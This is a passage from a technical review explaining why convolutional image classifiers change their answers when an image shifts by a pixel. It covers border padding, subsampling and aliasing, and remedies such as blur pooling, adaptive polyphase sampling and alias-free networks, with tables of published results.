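| Input | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 | 3 |
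| Layer 2 | 5 8 9 9 9 8 5 | 9 |
| Layer 3 | 13 22 26 27 26 22 13 | 27 |
| Layer 4 | 35 61 75 79 75 61 35 | 81 |

The wall looks the same everywhere, so any difference from the right-hand column comes from the border. After one layer, only the two end values are wrong. The error then spreads inwards, as in Ibort and colleagues' five-pixel example, and reaches the centre at the fourth layer, where the value is 79 instead of 81. By then the value at each place shows its distance from the nearest end. These values are symmetric, so they don't distinguish left from right, but a filter with weights 2, 1 and 0 would, because its first layer gives 1 at the left end and 3 everywhere else.

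In general, a row of N values needs ⌈N/(2r)⌉ layers before the border affects its centre, where r is again the filter's reach to each side and the half-brackets now mean rounding up. At full resolution, a photograph 224 pixels wide would need 112 layers of three-by-three filters. Real networks need far fewer because they subsample. Halving the width five times reduces 224 pixels to a map seven values wide, where the border affects the centre after four layers.

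Padding can reveal the border even when the image is a black wall and the padding is black too. Each layer usually adds a constant to its sums, so after the first layer the wall is no longer zero, but the new padding still is. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, saw this when they fed an all-zero image to a network that detects traffic lights. The feature maps were uniform on average after the first layer but had a rim one pixel wide after the second. In deeper layers, the rim grew into lines that moved inwards.

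### The same patch in two corners

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested whether networks learn to use the border, using a task that a shift-invariant network cannot do. They placed the same patch in the top left or bottom right of a black image and trained a network to classify its position. The network had one convolutional layer with a single five-by-five filter and zero padding, followed by ReLU and global max pooling. It classified the two positions perfectly.

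A smaller filter shows how this is possible. It replaces each number with its right-hand neighbour, which moves the whole row one place to the left, and the last step takes the maximum. The table also includes full convolution, a border rule new to this report. It pads the row with enough zeros for every weight in the filter to be applied to every pixel, so the output is longer than the input.

| Border rule | 1 0 0 0 0 becomes | Maximum | 0 0 0 0 1 becomes | Maximum |
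|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 |
| Zero padding | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| Circular padding | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| Full convolution | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

With zero padding, the response to the leftmost pixel falls outside the row and is lost, and without padding, the response to the next pixel is lost too. The maximum response then reveals which end the 1 was at, even though taking a maximum ignores position.

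To test how far from the border this works, Kayhan and van Gemert surrounded their two-corner images with black margins of up to 512 pixels. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, could still tell the two placements apart with a margin of 128 pixels. No pixel in a 224-pixel photograph is more than 112 pixels from a border, so the effect can cover the whole frame. Networks trained from scratch on the task worked at the greatest distances, but frozen filters from ordinary ImageNet training worked at greater distances than random ones. A network with a receptive field only 33 pixels wide failed far from the border, as expected from the way border effects spread inward.

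In the next experiment, position was a distraction. Each image showed a red block and a green block on a black background, and the label depended only on which block was further left. In the training images, however, pairs with red on the left were near the top, and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. One test set kept this bias and the other reversed it.

| Border rule | Accuracy, same bias as in training | Accuracy, bias reversed |
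|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 0.2% means the unpadded network had learned the height of the blocks instead of their order. Anyone who tested the four networks only on images from the same source as the training set, as is usual, would have picked it as the best.

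Circular padding and full convolution both removed the shortcut, so the networks had to learn the order of the colours. Full convolution did better because it keeps every response and brings in nothing from the opposite side. Kayhan and van Gemert attribute circular padding's lower score to the new content that wrapping creates. Wrapping is especially awkward in this task because it joins the image into a ring, where a block to the left of another is also to its right.

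The benefit was smaller on photographs. Four ResNets were trained on a 200-category part of ImageNet, then tested on whether they gave the same label to two diagonally shifted copies of a photograph. Full convolution raised the rate of agreement from 87.6% to 90.1% for ResNet-34 and from 90.8% to 91.7% for ResNet-101, which removed roughly 10% to 20% of the disagreements. It helped accuracy most when training data were scarce. With 50 photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with the full training set accuracy was about the same with or without full convolution. Training ResNet-50 with full convolution took 15% longer.

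### Reading position out of trained networks

A network trained only to name the subject of a photograph has no obvious reason to record where the subject is. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) looked for position information in two such networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* They froze the ImageNet weights and trained one extra convolutional layer, without padding, to turn the feature maps into an image that brightens steadily from left to right. This target was the same for every photograph, so the extra layer could match it only if the feature maps contained information about horizontal position.

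The rank correlation between output and target, for which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. The same layer applied directly to the photographs reached only 0.01. Plain white images, which contain nothing to locate, gave even higher correlations, 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152. Within VGG-16, the correlation rose from 0.10 for the first block of layers to 0.66 for the fifth. This rise is consistent with position information spreading inward from the borders, though the later blocks also have more feature maps to read from.

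When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG-16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Padding was therefore a major source of the position signal, but perhaps not the only one. The test was rough, because the weights had been trained with padding.

A year later, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, training a small five-layer network separately under each border rule and repeating the read-out. Zero padding gave a correlation of 0.41 and circular padding 0.30. Replicate padding, which repeats the outermost pixel, gave 0.22, and reflect padding, which mirrors the pixels near the border, gave 0.21. No padding gave 0.20.

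Circular padding came second, which seems odd because it removed the shortcut in the red-green task. The likely reason is that opposite edges of a photograph rarely match, so wrapping creates a seam in the same place in every photograph. Even if a network is perfectly equivariant to cyclic shifts, its output can still reveal where the seam is.

Using no padding came last in one experiment but had the worst shortcut in the other because the two experiments measure different things. Without padding, every value in a feature map depends only on recorded pixels, so a read-out layer has no artificial zeros to detect. But pixels near the border contribute to fewer outputs, so a final maximum or average can miss a subject there.

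Full convolution keeps every response to the subject, but its zeros still mark the border. When Islam and colleagues applied their read-out layer directly to photographs with one zero of padding on each side, the correlation was 0.27. With two zeros, the amount that full convolution needs for a three-by-three filter, it was 0.40. The padding matched the black background of the red-green images, but it seldom matches the background of photographs. That may partly explain why full convolution did so well on coloured blocks and only modestly on ImageNet.

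In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) looked for individual filters that detect padding. They compared each filter's responses along each border with its most extreme responses in the interior. Padding looks like an edge, so ordinary edge detectors respond to it too. They therefore counted a filter as padding-aware only if its border responses stood out even from its responses to real edges. By this test, 81 filters in ResNet-50 were padding-aware, or 2.0% of those examined, compared with 2.7% in MobileNetV3 and 1.7% in GoogLeNet. The count depends on the threshold, and a slightly looser one raised ResNet-50's total to 193.

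Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then switched only those 81 filters from zero to reflect padding, without retraining. Over the ImageNet validation photographs, the total probability for "cheetah" rose by 10% and that for "drum" fell by 9%. The same switch in 81 randomly chosen filters had much less effect on most categories. Even among the 5,000 photographs whose outputs changed most, only 67 changed label. So the padding-aware filters affect the probabilities the network assigns to many categories but seldom determine the label by themselves. They also object that the network wastes weights and computation on recognising a constant.

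### Padding on one side only

Zero padding is meant to be the same on all sides, but a stride of two can make it lopsided. For example, when a filter of width three moves along a row of four values, a b c d, with one zero added at each end, it covers 0 a b, then b c d, and stops. It uses the left zero but never reaches the right one. With five values, it covers 0 a b, b c d and d e 0, and uses both zeros.

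The usual ImageNet width of 224 pixels has this problem at every step, because 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14 are all even. In ResNets, zeros therefore appear at the top and left of the subsampling layers' inputs but not at the bottom and right. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average filters near these layers were visibly asymmetric. A width of 225 avoids the problem because the successive widths, 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15, are all odd. The researchers retrained five networks after adding one row and one column of constant padding to each photograph, which added no image content. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in all five, including a rise from 75.65% to 76.01% for ResNet-50.

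Such gains are small, but an average over ImageNet can hide a serious local failure. Alsallakh and colleagues began with a detector, a network that locates objects as well as naming them. It found a traffic light in one frame of a road video but missed it in the next, after the car had moved slightly. They traced the miss to a horizontal band near the top of the frame, where the lines from the padding raised the score for "background". In one scene, a clearly visible light inside the band received a detection score of 7%, and moving the picture up or down raised the score again.

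Mirror padding made the detector's scores much more even across the frame. Retraining with it raised average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 49.6% to 57.0%, counting only detections that overlapped the true box by at least half. The artefact affects small objects most, because an object such as a traffic light covers only a few positions in a feature map and the artefact can be as strong as the response to it. ImageNet subjects are larger and mostly lie away from the border.

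### Separate weights for each place

A flattened final layer reveals position more directly than padding does. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) explains that a shift rearranges the flattened values while the weights stay where they are. Suppose the last feature map is 0 3 0 and the next layer has the weights 1, 2 and 4 for its three places. The score is 6. If the subject moves one place to the right, the map becomes 0 0 3 and the score becomes 12. The mean of the map is 1 in both cases, so a score based on the mean would not change.

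Training could in principle make a fully connected final layer's weights equal across positions, but the design doesn't require it. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) reaches the same result using neural kernels, which describe a network by how similar it makes any two images. With global average pooling, all shifted copies of an image are equally similar to one another, whereas with a fully connected final layer their similarity generally depends on the size of the shift.

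Like flattening, normalisation layers can introduce separate weights for different positions. Most networks include these layers, which rescale feature maps to keep their values in a convenient range and then apply a learned adjustment. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) shows that this adjustment breaks equivariance to whole-pixel shifts if it differs from place to place. Using a single adjustment for each feature map avoids this problem.

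For a 224-pixel photograph, VGG-16 ends with 512 feature maps of 7 by 7, or 25,088 values. A final layer that connects these values directly to 160 categories has about 4 million weights, while one that connects only the average of each map has 81,920.

In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the extra weights. They kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers, attached different final layers and trained these on 160 ImageNet categories. They then tested the networks on photographs shifted by up to 50 pixels in each direction. To avoid black strips, they tiled copies of each photograph and moved a window over the tiles, which amounts to a cyclic shift. "Loss" in the table is the average drop in accuracy compared with unshifted photographs.

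| Final layers | Mean accuracy over all shifts | Loss | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fully connected layers | 0.64 | 0.09 | 5,243,040 |
| Averages of the last maps only | 0.664 | 0.06 | 82,080 |
| Averages from several depths | 0.636 | 0.05 | 235,680 |
| Several depths, with flattening | 0.67 | 0.09 | 5,478,560 |

Averaging the last feature maps cut the loss by a third and slightly raised mean accuracy, while using under 2% of the trainable weights. The flattened version in the last row had the highest mean accuracy, but only by 0.006, and it was as sensitive to shifts as the original. Position-specific weights therefore helped very little in naming subjects.

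The same figures count against the paper's description of the modified network as invariant "by construction", because two thirds of the loss remained after the fully connected layers were removed. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to subsampling, because in a simpler test on handwritten digits accuracy rose and fell with the same period as the pooling step. VGG-16 also pads with zeros, and the experiment did not vary the padding.

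Average pooling can't remove position dependence that is already in the feature maps. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) put small CIFAR-10 pictures into one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18, which ends in global average pooling, to identify the cell. It was 100% accurate on grids of up to 7 by 7 cells. After pooling, position can still be encoded in which maps respond. If one map responds only to content at the top left and another only to content at the bottom right, their averages are enough to tell those cells apart. Shuffling the order of the averages before the final layer cut accuracy on the largest grid to 21.4%. Because this network was trained to report location, the result shows that position information can pass through pooling but gives little evidence of how much does so in an ordinary classifier.

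*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) comes close to isolating the effect of the border. It tests a small CIFAR-10 classifier with two convolutional layers, a stride of one and global average pooling. The classifier has no subsampling and its final step does not depend on position, so it violates only one of the proof's three premises, that there is no border. Across 100 test images, each shifted by one pixel in all eight directions, the label stayed the same in 85% of cases. The failures were concentrated among diagonal shifts.

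The network's padding may not explain all of the failures, because each shift also pushed some pixels out of the image and filled the gap with zeros. In a 32-by-32 image, a one-pixel sideways shift replaces 3.1% of the pixels and a diagonal one 6.2%. Padding affects the outer two rings of the second layer's maps, or 23% of their positions. The network was also trained only briefly, on 10,000 pictures, and many of its decisions probably had narrow margins. Even so, a 15% failure rate is high for a network that meets two of the three premises exactly.

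### Is the signal worth keeping?

Position can be useful evidence. Sofas tend to be at the bottom of a photograph and the sky at the top, and Kayhan and van Gemert say that a network should use location where it truly separates the categories. They worry that with little data it will also learn accidental links, as in the red-green task. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues say the border's usefulness depends on framing. A retinal scan or a fixed security camera shows the same layout every time, so the border is a helpful landmark, while in everyday photographs its placement mostly depends on where someone happened to point the camera.

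Segmentation is the usual example of a task that needs position. Islam and colleagues found that a VGG network trained for it gave a read-out correlation of 0.98, against 0.74 for the one trained to classify. But that doesn't settle whether zero padding helps *because* it marks position. In the 2021 follow-up, Islam and colleagues compared border rules on street scenes, scoring the overlap between predicted and true regions:

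| Border rule | Whole image | Outermost 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | 74.0% | 72.6% |
| Reflect padding | 73.9% | 71.9% |
| No padding | 69.1% | 63.7% |

They read this as support for the value of position. However, the large gap is between padding and no padding, and a network without padding loses image content near the border as well as a positional landmark. Reflect padding carries much less information about position than zero padding, yet it scored only 0.1 points lower, or 0.7 lower in the outermost band. On texture recognition, where position should be irrelevant, reflect padding did better. On one set of ground surfaces, ResNet-50 scored 85.0% with reflect padding and 81.7% with zero padding. The evidence that zero padding provides useful information about position is therefore thin, at least for street scenes.

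Every alternative has a price, though, and none is best for all tasks:

| Border rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| No padding | Maps shrink. A corner pixel enters one output of a three-by-three filter, an interior pixel nine. |
| Zero padding | The zeros mark the border in every layer. A corner pixel enters four outputs. |
| Full convolution | Maps grow with every layer, which costs time and memory. The zeros still mark the border. |
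| Circular padding | Unrelated content from the opposite side meets at a seam. |
| Reflect or replicate padding | The network sees invented content, and pixels near the border can count too little or too much. |

Zero padding has remained the default partly because it is fast. Alsallakh and colleagues report that training and running a network can be up to 50% faster with it than with the other padding methods.

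Padding can also be learned. Mukai and Yamanaka (2023), in *Improving Translation Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Peripheral Prediction Padding*, added small networks that predict the padding values from nearby values in the feature map, and trained them together with a segmentation network. They cut each of 100 photographs into overlapping crops and counted the pixels that received different labels in different crops. The share was 64.8% with zero padding and 61.0% with the most consistent version of their method. That version was almost as accurate, but training took about three times as long and each prediction about 25% longer. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from the crops themselves, because they cut off different parts of the subject.

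A later comparison suggests why better padding helps so little. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) tested a related idea, extrapolating each feature map linearly past its border, in networks that enlarge pictures and restore fine detail. Quality improved slightly, mainly near the borders. But the networks had learned to compensate for the border under every padding rule, and even with zero padding they reduced the extra error there to about the same level. Zero padding still gave a slightly higher error over the whole picture, which fits the idea that the compensation uses up capacity. The paper also warns that for photographs of objects, where framing carries information, a network without zero padding may need another source of information about position.

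## Why a shift of one pixel can change the answer

A network can change its answer when the image moves by one pixel, even when circular padding and cyclic shifts remove border effects. The main cause is subsampling, which violates the proof's second premise, that every layer returns one value for each position it receives.

### Even and odd positions

Azulay and Weiss explain the failure with a part detector, a filter that responds only when one particular part of the subject lies exactly at the centre of its patch. Suppose the part is a cat's ear and the feature map has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. A stride of two keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6.

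| Ear at position | Full map | After a stride of two | Sum of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 |

The full map sums to 1 wherever the ear is, but the sampled map sums to 1 or 0 depending on whether the ear's position is even or odd. Later layers cannot recover an ear that the sampling skipped.

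The same fault affects stripes differently. If the layer keeps only the even positions, the map 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 becomes 1 1 1 1, but after a shift by one it becomes 0 0 0 0. The fine stripes have turned into a uniform bright or dark area. This is called aliasing, and it happens when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail, which then appears as coarse detail that wasn't in the original. The same thing happens in film when frames are too far apart in time, which is why wheels on screen sometimes seem to turn backwards.

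Let S be the sum of all values in the map, and let A be the sum of the values at even positions minus the sum at odd positions. The even-position values then add up to (S + A)/2 and the odd-position values to (S − A)/2. A cyclic shift by one pixel swaps these two sums, so the pooled value stays the same only if A = 0. For the ear detector, S is 1 and A is 1 or −1, so one sum is 1 and the other is 0, which is the largest possible error.

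A shift of two pixels does no harm here because it moves the sampled map by exactly one place. If another layer with a stride of two follows, its input must also move by an even number of places, so the strides multiply and the image must move by a multiple of four pixels. Zhang observed this in VGG, where the interval between safe shifts doubled at each of the five subsampling steps. In InceptionResNetV2, a much deeper network, Azulay and Weiss put the combined factor at 60, so only one shift in 60 is safe in each direction, or one in 3,600 overall. Other shifts may still leave the label unchanged, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

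### When subsampling is harmless

According to the sampling theorem of Nyquist and Shannon, evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if the sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency. A stride of two meets this condition only if every pattern in the feature map takes more than four positions to repeat. The stripes repeat every two positions, and a single spike like the ear's contains all frequencies, so both violate the condition.

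Azulay and Weiss use a property called shiftability, which they take from work on image filters by Simoncelli and colleagues in 1992. Write r(x) for the detector's response at position x, and xᵢ for the positions that the stride keeps. The response is shiftable if the kept values are enough to fill in all the others by a fixed interpolation rule B:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ) for every x.

Pooling over the kept positions is then invariant. Summing both sides over all x gives

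Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is the total weight of the interpolation rule and is the same for every kept position. The left-hand side is the sum over the full map, which a shift does not change. The sum over the kept positions is the same number divided by K, so a shift does not change it either.

A less finicky detector comes close to satisfying the condition. Let the ear produce the responses 1 4 6 4 1 around its position instead of a single 1:

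| | Ear in the middle | Ear one place to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Full map | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| After a stride of two | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 |
| After subtracting 5 and applying ReLU | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 |

The sampled values differ, but their sums agree. This detector still lets through some detail that is too fine, but plain sums agree after one stride of two as long as A is zero, and here A = 1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 0.

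The last two rows show why this is not enough for a neural network, whose layers also add a constant and apply ReLU. With a constant of −5, the response stays positive in one position and becomes zero in the other. (The example comes from Azulay and Weiss, who treat 5 as a threshold and keep the whole 6, so their sums are 0 and 6.) ReLU has turned a smooth bump back into a spike, which contains a lot of fine detail.

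Placing the ReLU after the sampling makes no difference. Azulay and Weiss show that subsampling and then applying further layers gives the same result as applying spread-out versions of those layers at full resolution and subsampling last. Any fine detail that a later ReLU creates therefore counts as detail that the sampling missed. A perfect blur doesn't help either. In their second example, an ideal filter removes everything above the permitted frequency, and both sampled maps sum to 1. One map has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while the largest values in the other are about 0.64, so a ReLU with a threshold of 0.7 keeps part of the first map and nothing of the second.

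### One pixel, 1,000 photographs

To find out how often this matters, Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and six trained networks, three each from the software libraries Keras and PyTorch. They made pairs of images that differed by one pixel, in four ways:

- **Crop.** They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
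- **Black canvas.** They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel.
- **Filled canvas.** They did the same, but filled the canvas with colours blended from nearby pixels of the photograph.
- **Resizing.** They left the small photograph where it was and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

People can't see the difference within any of these pairs. The networks changed their label in anything from about 5% of cases to nearly 30%:

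| Network | Label changed, crop | Label changed, black canvas |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

These failure rates come from applying one fixed change to every photograph, without searching for a damaging shift. The two versions of ResNet50 have the same architecture, but their failure rates on crops differ by a factor of two, so the trained weights also matter a good deal.

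To check whether the label changed only when two categories were nearly tied, Azulay and Weiss also measured how far the probability of the original top label moved. For the Keras ResNet50 on the black canvas, it moved by 9.3 percentage points on average, including the many photographs where it barely changed. Near-ties alone can't explain a change that large. They also trained simple classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time. The rate rose with depth, as expected if each subsampling step makes the network more sensitive to shifts.

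Azulay and Weiss distinguish two kinds of invariance to answer the objection that failures on a small picture in the middle of a black rectangle may mean little, since the networks were never trained on such images. A classifier might give the same answer to *any* pattern and its shifted copy, as it would if it used only the image's power spectrum, or it might do so only for patterns like those it was trained on. The convolutional architecture was supposed to provide the first kind, so an unnatural image is as good a counterexample as a natural one.

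The reply successfully rebuts the claim about architecture. But the crop figures are the fairer estimate of how often a classifier fails in use, and Azulay and Weiss's results support the objection on this point. When they enlarged the embedded photograph to nearly the full input size, the failure rate fell from about 30% to about 10%. They attribute the difference to what the networks learned from their training images.

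They also tested the diagnosis directly by training a small network on CIFAR-10 without subsampling. It was perfectly invariant to shifts when tested on shrunken pictures placed on a black background, a format absent from its training data. Its accuracy was roughly 80%, about the same as that of a matching network with subsampling. Removing subsampling requires too much computation for large photographs. Zhang calculates that removing the strides from VGG would multiply the computation in its successive blocks by 4, 16, 64 and 256.

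### Blurring before subsampling

The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Early networks did something like this with average pooling, but max pooling replaced it because it gave better accuracy. Zhang pointed out that max pooling can be combined with blurring. Max pooling with a stride of two takes the maximum at every position and then discards half the results, so a blur can be applied between these two steps.

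Zhang's example uses the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, treated as a circle, and the maximum of each number and its right-hand neighbour. The blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each of its two neighbours.

| | Full row | Even positions | Odd positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Maximum, then blur | 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

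Without the blur, a one-pixel shift changes the sum of the samples from 2 to 4, but with the blur the sum is 3 before and after the shift. Zhang applies the same method to strided convolutions by running the layer with a stride of one, followed by ReLU and then a blur with a stride of two. The blur has fixed weights, and Zhang tried widths of two to seven.

On ImageNet, under crop shifts, the five-wide blur raised ResNet50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%. That removed about a fifth of the disagreements, a larger reduction than doubling the number of layers achieved. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information. The same happened in all the architectures tested. On CIFAR-10, under cyclic shifts, the gains were much larger. The widest blur raised the consistency of a VGG trained without shifted images from 88.1% to 98.1%, but each prediction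 took 12% longer.

Zhang also let training adjust the blur, starting from the fixed weights. Accuracy held, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-wide blur. Training could have left the weights unchanged, but the training objective did not reward consistency.

Blurring gives no exact guarantee for any kind of shift, because of the ReLUs that come later. Other reasons for the modest gain on ImageNet are that Zhang left the first strided convolution of ResNet50 unchanged to save computation, and that crop shifts also change the content at the border. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift on the black canvas still changed the label about 15% of the time.

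### Choosing the grid by content

A stride of two can keep the even positions or the odd ones, and ordinary networks always keep the even ones. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, proposed to let the values decide. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, has three steps for a stride of s:

1. Split the feature map into its s² possible sampled versions, one for each starting position.
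2. Compute the size of each version, for example the sum of its squared values over all channels.
3. Keep the largest version and discard the others.

The row 4 0 1 3 0 2 from the earlier examples shows what this achieves, and where it stops working:

| Kind of shift | Row | Even positions (squares) | Odd positions (squares) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 0 1 3 0 2 | 4 1 0 (17) | 0 3 2 (13) | 4 1 0 |
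| Cyclic | 2 4 0 1 3 0 | 2 0 3 (13) | 4 1 0 (17) | 4 1 0 |
| Zero-padded | 0 4 0 1 3 0 | 0 0 3 (9) | 4 1 0 (17) | 4 1 0 |
| Crop | 7 4 0 1 3 0 | 7 0 3 (58) | 4 1 0 (17) | 7 0 3 |

A cyclic shift only changes which version is called even and which odd, so the largest one stays the largest. The kept values are therefore identical up to a shift, and they remain so after ReLU, which avoids the problem that limits blurring. With circular padding and global average pooling, the network is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts by whole pixels, for any image and any weights. The crop shift breaks this invariance because a single new value, the 7, changes which grid is chosen.

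The guarantee does not always hold. If two versions are exactly the same size, the choice between them is arbitrary, which affected 2 and 10 photographs out of 50,000 in two ImageNet tests. The feature maps must also have even widths. On CIFAR-10 pictures cut to 30 by 30 pixels, which produce odd widths inside the network, consistency fell to 98.1%.

In ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the method raised consistency under cyclic shifts from 80.4% to 100% and accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. These networks had seen no shifted images in training, which probably explains most of the gain in accuracy. When training on CIFAR-10 included random shifts, accuracy was about the same with and without the method. The method increased the time per prediction from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds.

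With ordinary zero padding and zero-padded shifts of up to three pixels, ResNet-18 with the method had a consistency of 95.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.8% for the standard network. Adding a blur raised this to 96.3%. The method therefore still helps when its assumptions fail, but it cannot prevent the border from lowering consistency by several points.

### Networks without aliasing

If a camera turns slightly, the picture may shift by half a pixel rather than a whole one, which changes every recorded value. Michaeli and colleagues use the sampling theorem to define such a shift on a grid of numbers. They take the one smooth curve through the samples that contains no frequency too high for the grid, slide it by half a pixel and sample it again. Choosing between even and odd positions does not help with this kind of shift, because neither set of values recurs afterward.

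Their answer is to remove aliasing everywhere, including in the nonlinear functions. ReLU creates arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite grid can represent its output faithfully. A polynomial creates only a limited range of new frequencies. Squaring a signal, for example, at most doubles its highest frequency. Chaman and Dokmanić had already noticed that polynomials cause less aliasing. They also offer a proof that, after ideal blurring, the values at even and odd positions have equal sums when raised to any power. This is true for squares but not for cubes. For example, the smooth wave 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 repeats every six positions, so it satisfies the sampling theorem. Its values are 1, −0.5, −0.5 at even positions and 0.5, −1, 0.5 at odd ones. The squares add up to 1.5 on both grids, but the cubes add up to 0.75 on the even grid and −0.75 on the odd one.

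Michaeli and colleagues avoid this by giving the polynomial room to work in. For a polynomial of degree d:

1. Interpolate the feature map onto a grid (d + 1)/2 times finer.
2. Apply the polynomial to each value.
3. Remove all frequencies that the original grid could not hold.
4. Return to the original grid.

For squaring, the finer grid has 1.5 times the resolution of the original. If the original grid can represent frequencies up to 1, the finer one can represent them up to 1.5, and the squared signal contains frequencies up to 2. Those between 1.5 and 2 alias to frequencies between 1 and 1.5, which the third step removes, so everything below 1 is correct.

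The network also needs circular padding instead of zeros, an ideal blur before every subsampling step, and normalisation layers that rescale a whole map by one number instead of treating each position separately. Together, these changes make the network exactly invariant to cyclic shifts of any distance, including fractions of a pixel. The comparison below uses ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with circular padding and cyclic shifts throughout. The worst case covers all shifts up to about 31 pixels in each direction, in half-pixel steps.

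| | Standard | Grid chosen by content | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.1% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Consistency, whole pixels | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Consistency, half pixels | 92.0% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel steps | 73.7% | 79.7% | 81.0% |
| Training time | 84 hours | 93 hours | 418 hours |

The alias-free network loses about one point of ordinary accuracy, which Michaeli and colleagues attribute mainly to the new normalisation, but gains seven points of worst-case accuracy. Training takes five times as long and prediction more than six times as long, although they expect better-optimised code to reduce the difference.

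Michaeli and colleagues point out that some images do behave cyclically, such as retinal scans, which have a uniform background, and panoramic images, which wrap round. There is no such guarantee for ordinary photographs, but the network still did better than its rivals on crop shifts. When an adversary could move the crop by up to ten pixels, its worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points higher than the standard network's and 2 points higher than that of the content-chosen grid.

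### Realistic shifts of one pixel

Shifman and Weiss asked how much protection remains when the crop shifts by a small, realistic amount. They selected 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose subject stays in the frame in every crop they used, so a changed answer could not be caused by the subject leaving the frame. Besides convolutional networks, they tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two large models trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Both are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

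The table gives worst-case robustness for the label and for the nearest neighbour, which is the most similar of about 1,300 images in the same category, as measured by the network's internal description.

| Network | Nearest neighbour, 1 pixel | Label, 1 pixel | Nearest neighbour, 9 pixels | Label, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 46% | 86% | 10% | 70% |
| OpenCLIP | 57% | 85% | 22% | 65% |
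| DINOv2 | 62% | 93% | 27% | 84% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 90% | 97% | 55% | 88% |

Neither scale nor signal processing solves the problem. DINOv2 was the most accurate model in the study, but in 38% of photographs some one-pixel shift changed its nearest neighbour. The alias-free network scored perfectly under cyclic shifts but still failed in 10% of photographs.

The two measures differ widely for DINOv2, at 62% and 93%, because one is more sensitive to small changes in the description. A label changes only if the description crosses the boundary between two categories, and most photographs lie some way from any boundary. The nearest neighbour is chosen from many images of the same kind of thing. If two photographs of golf balls match the original with similarities of 0.801 and 0.800, a change of 0.002 can swap them, though the description has hardly moved. An accurate, confident classifier's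 labels are also somewhat robust even when its descriptions move, because those descriptions tend to lie far from the boundaries.

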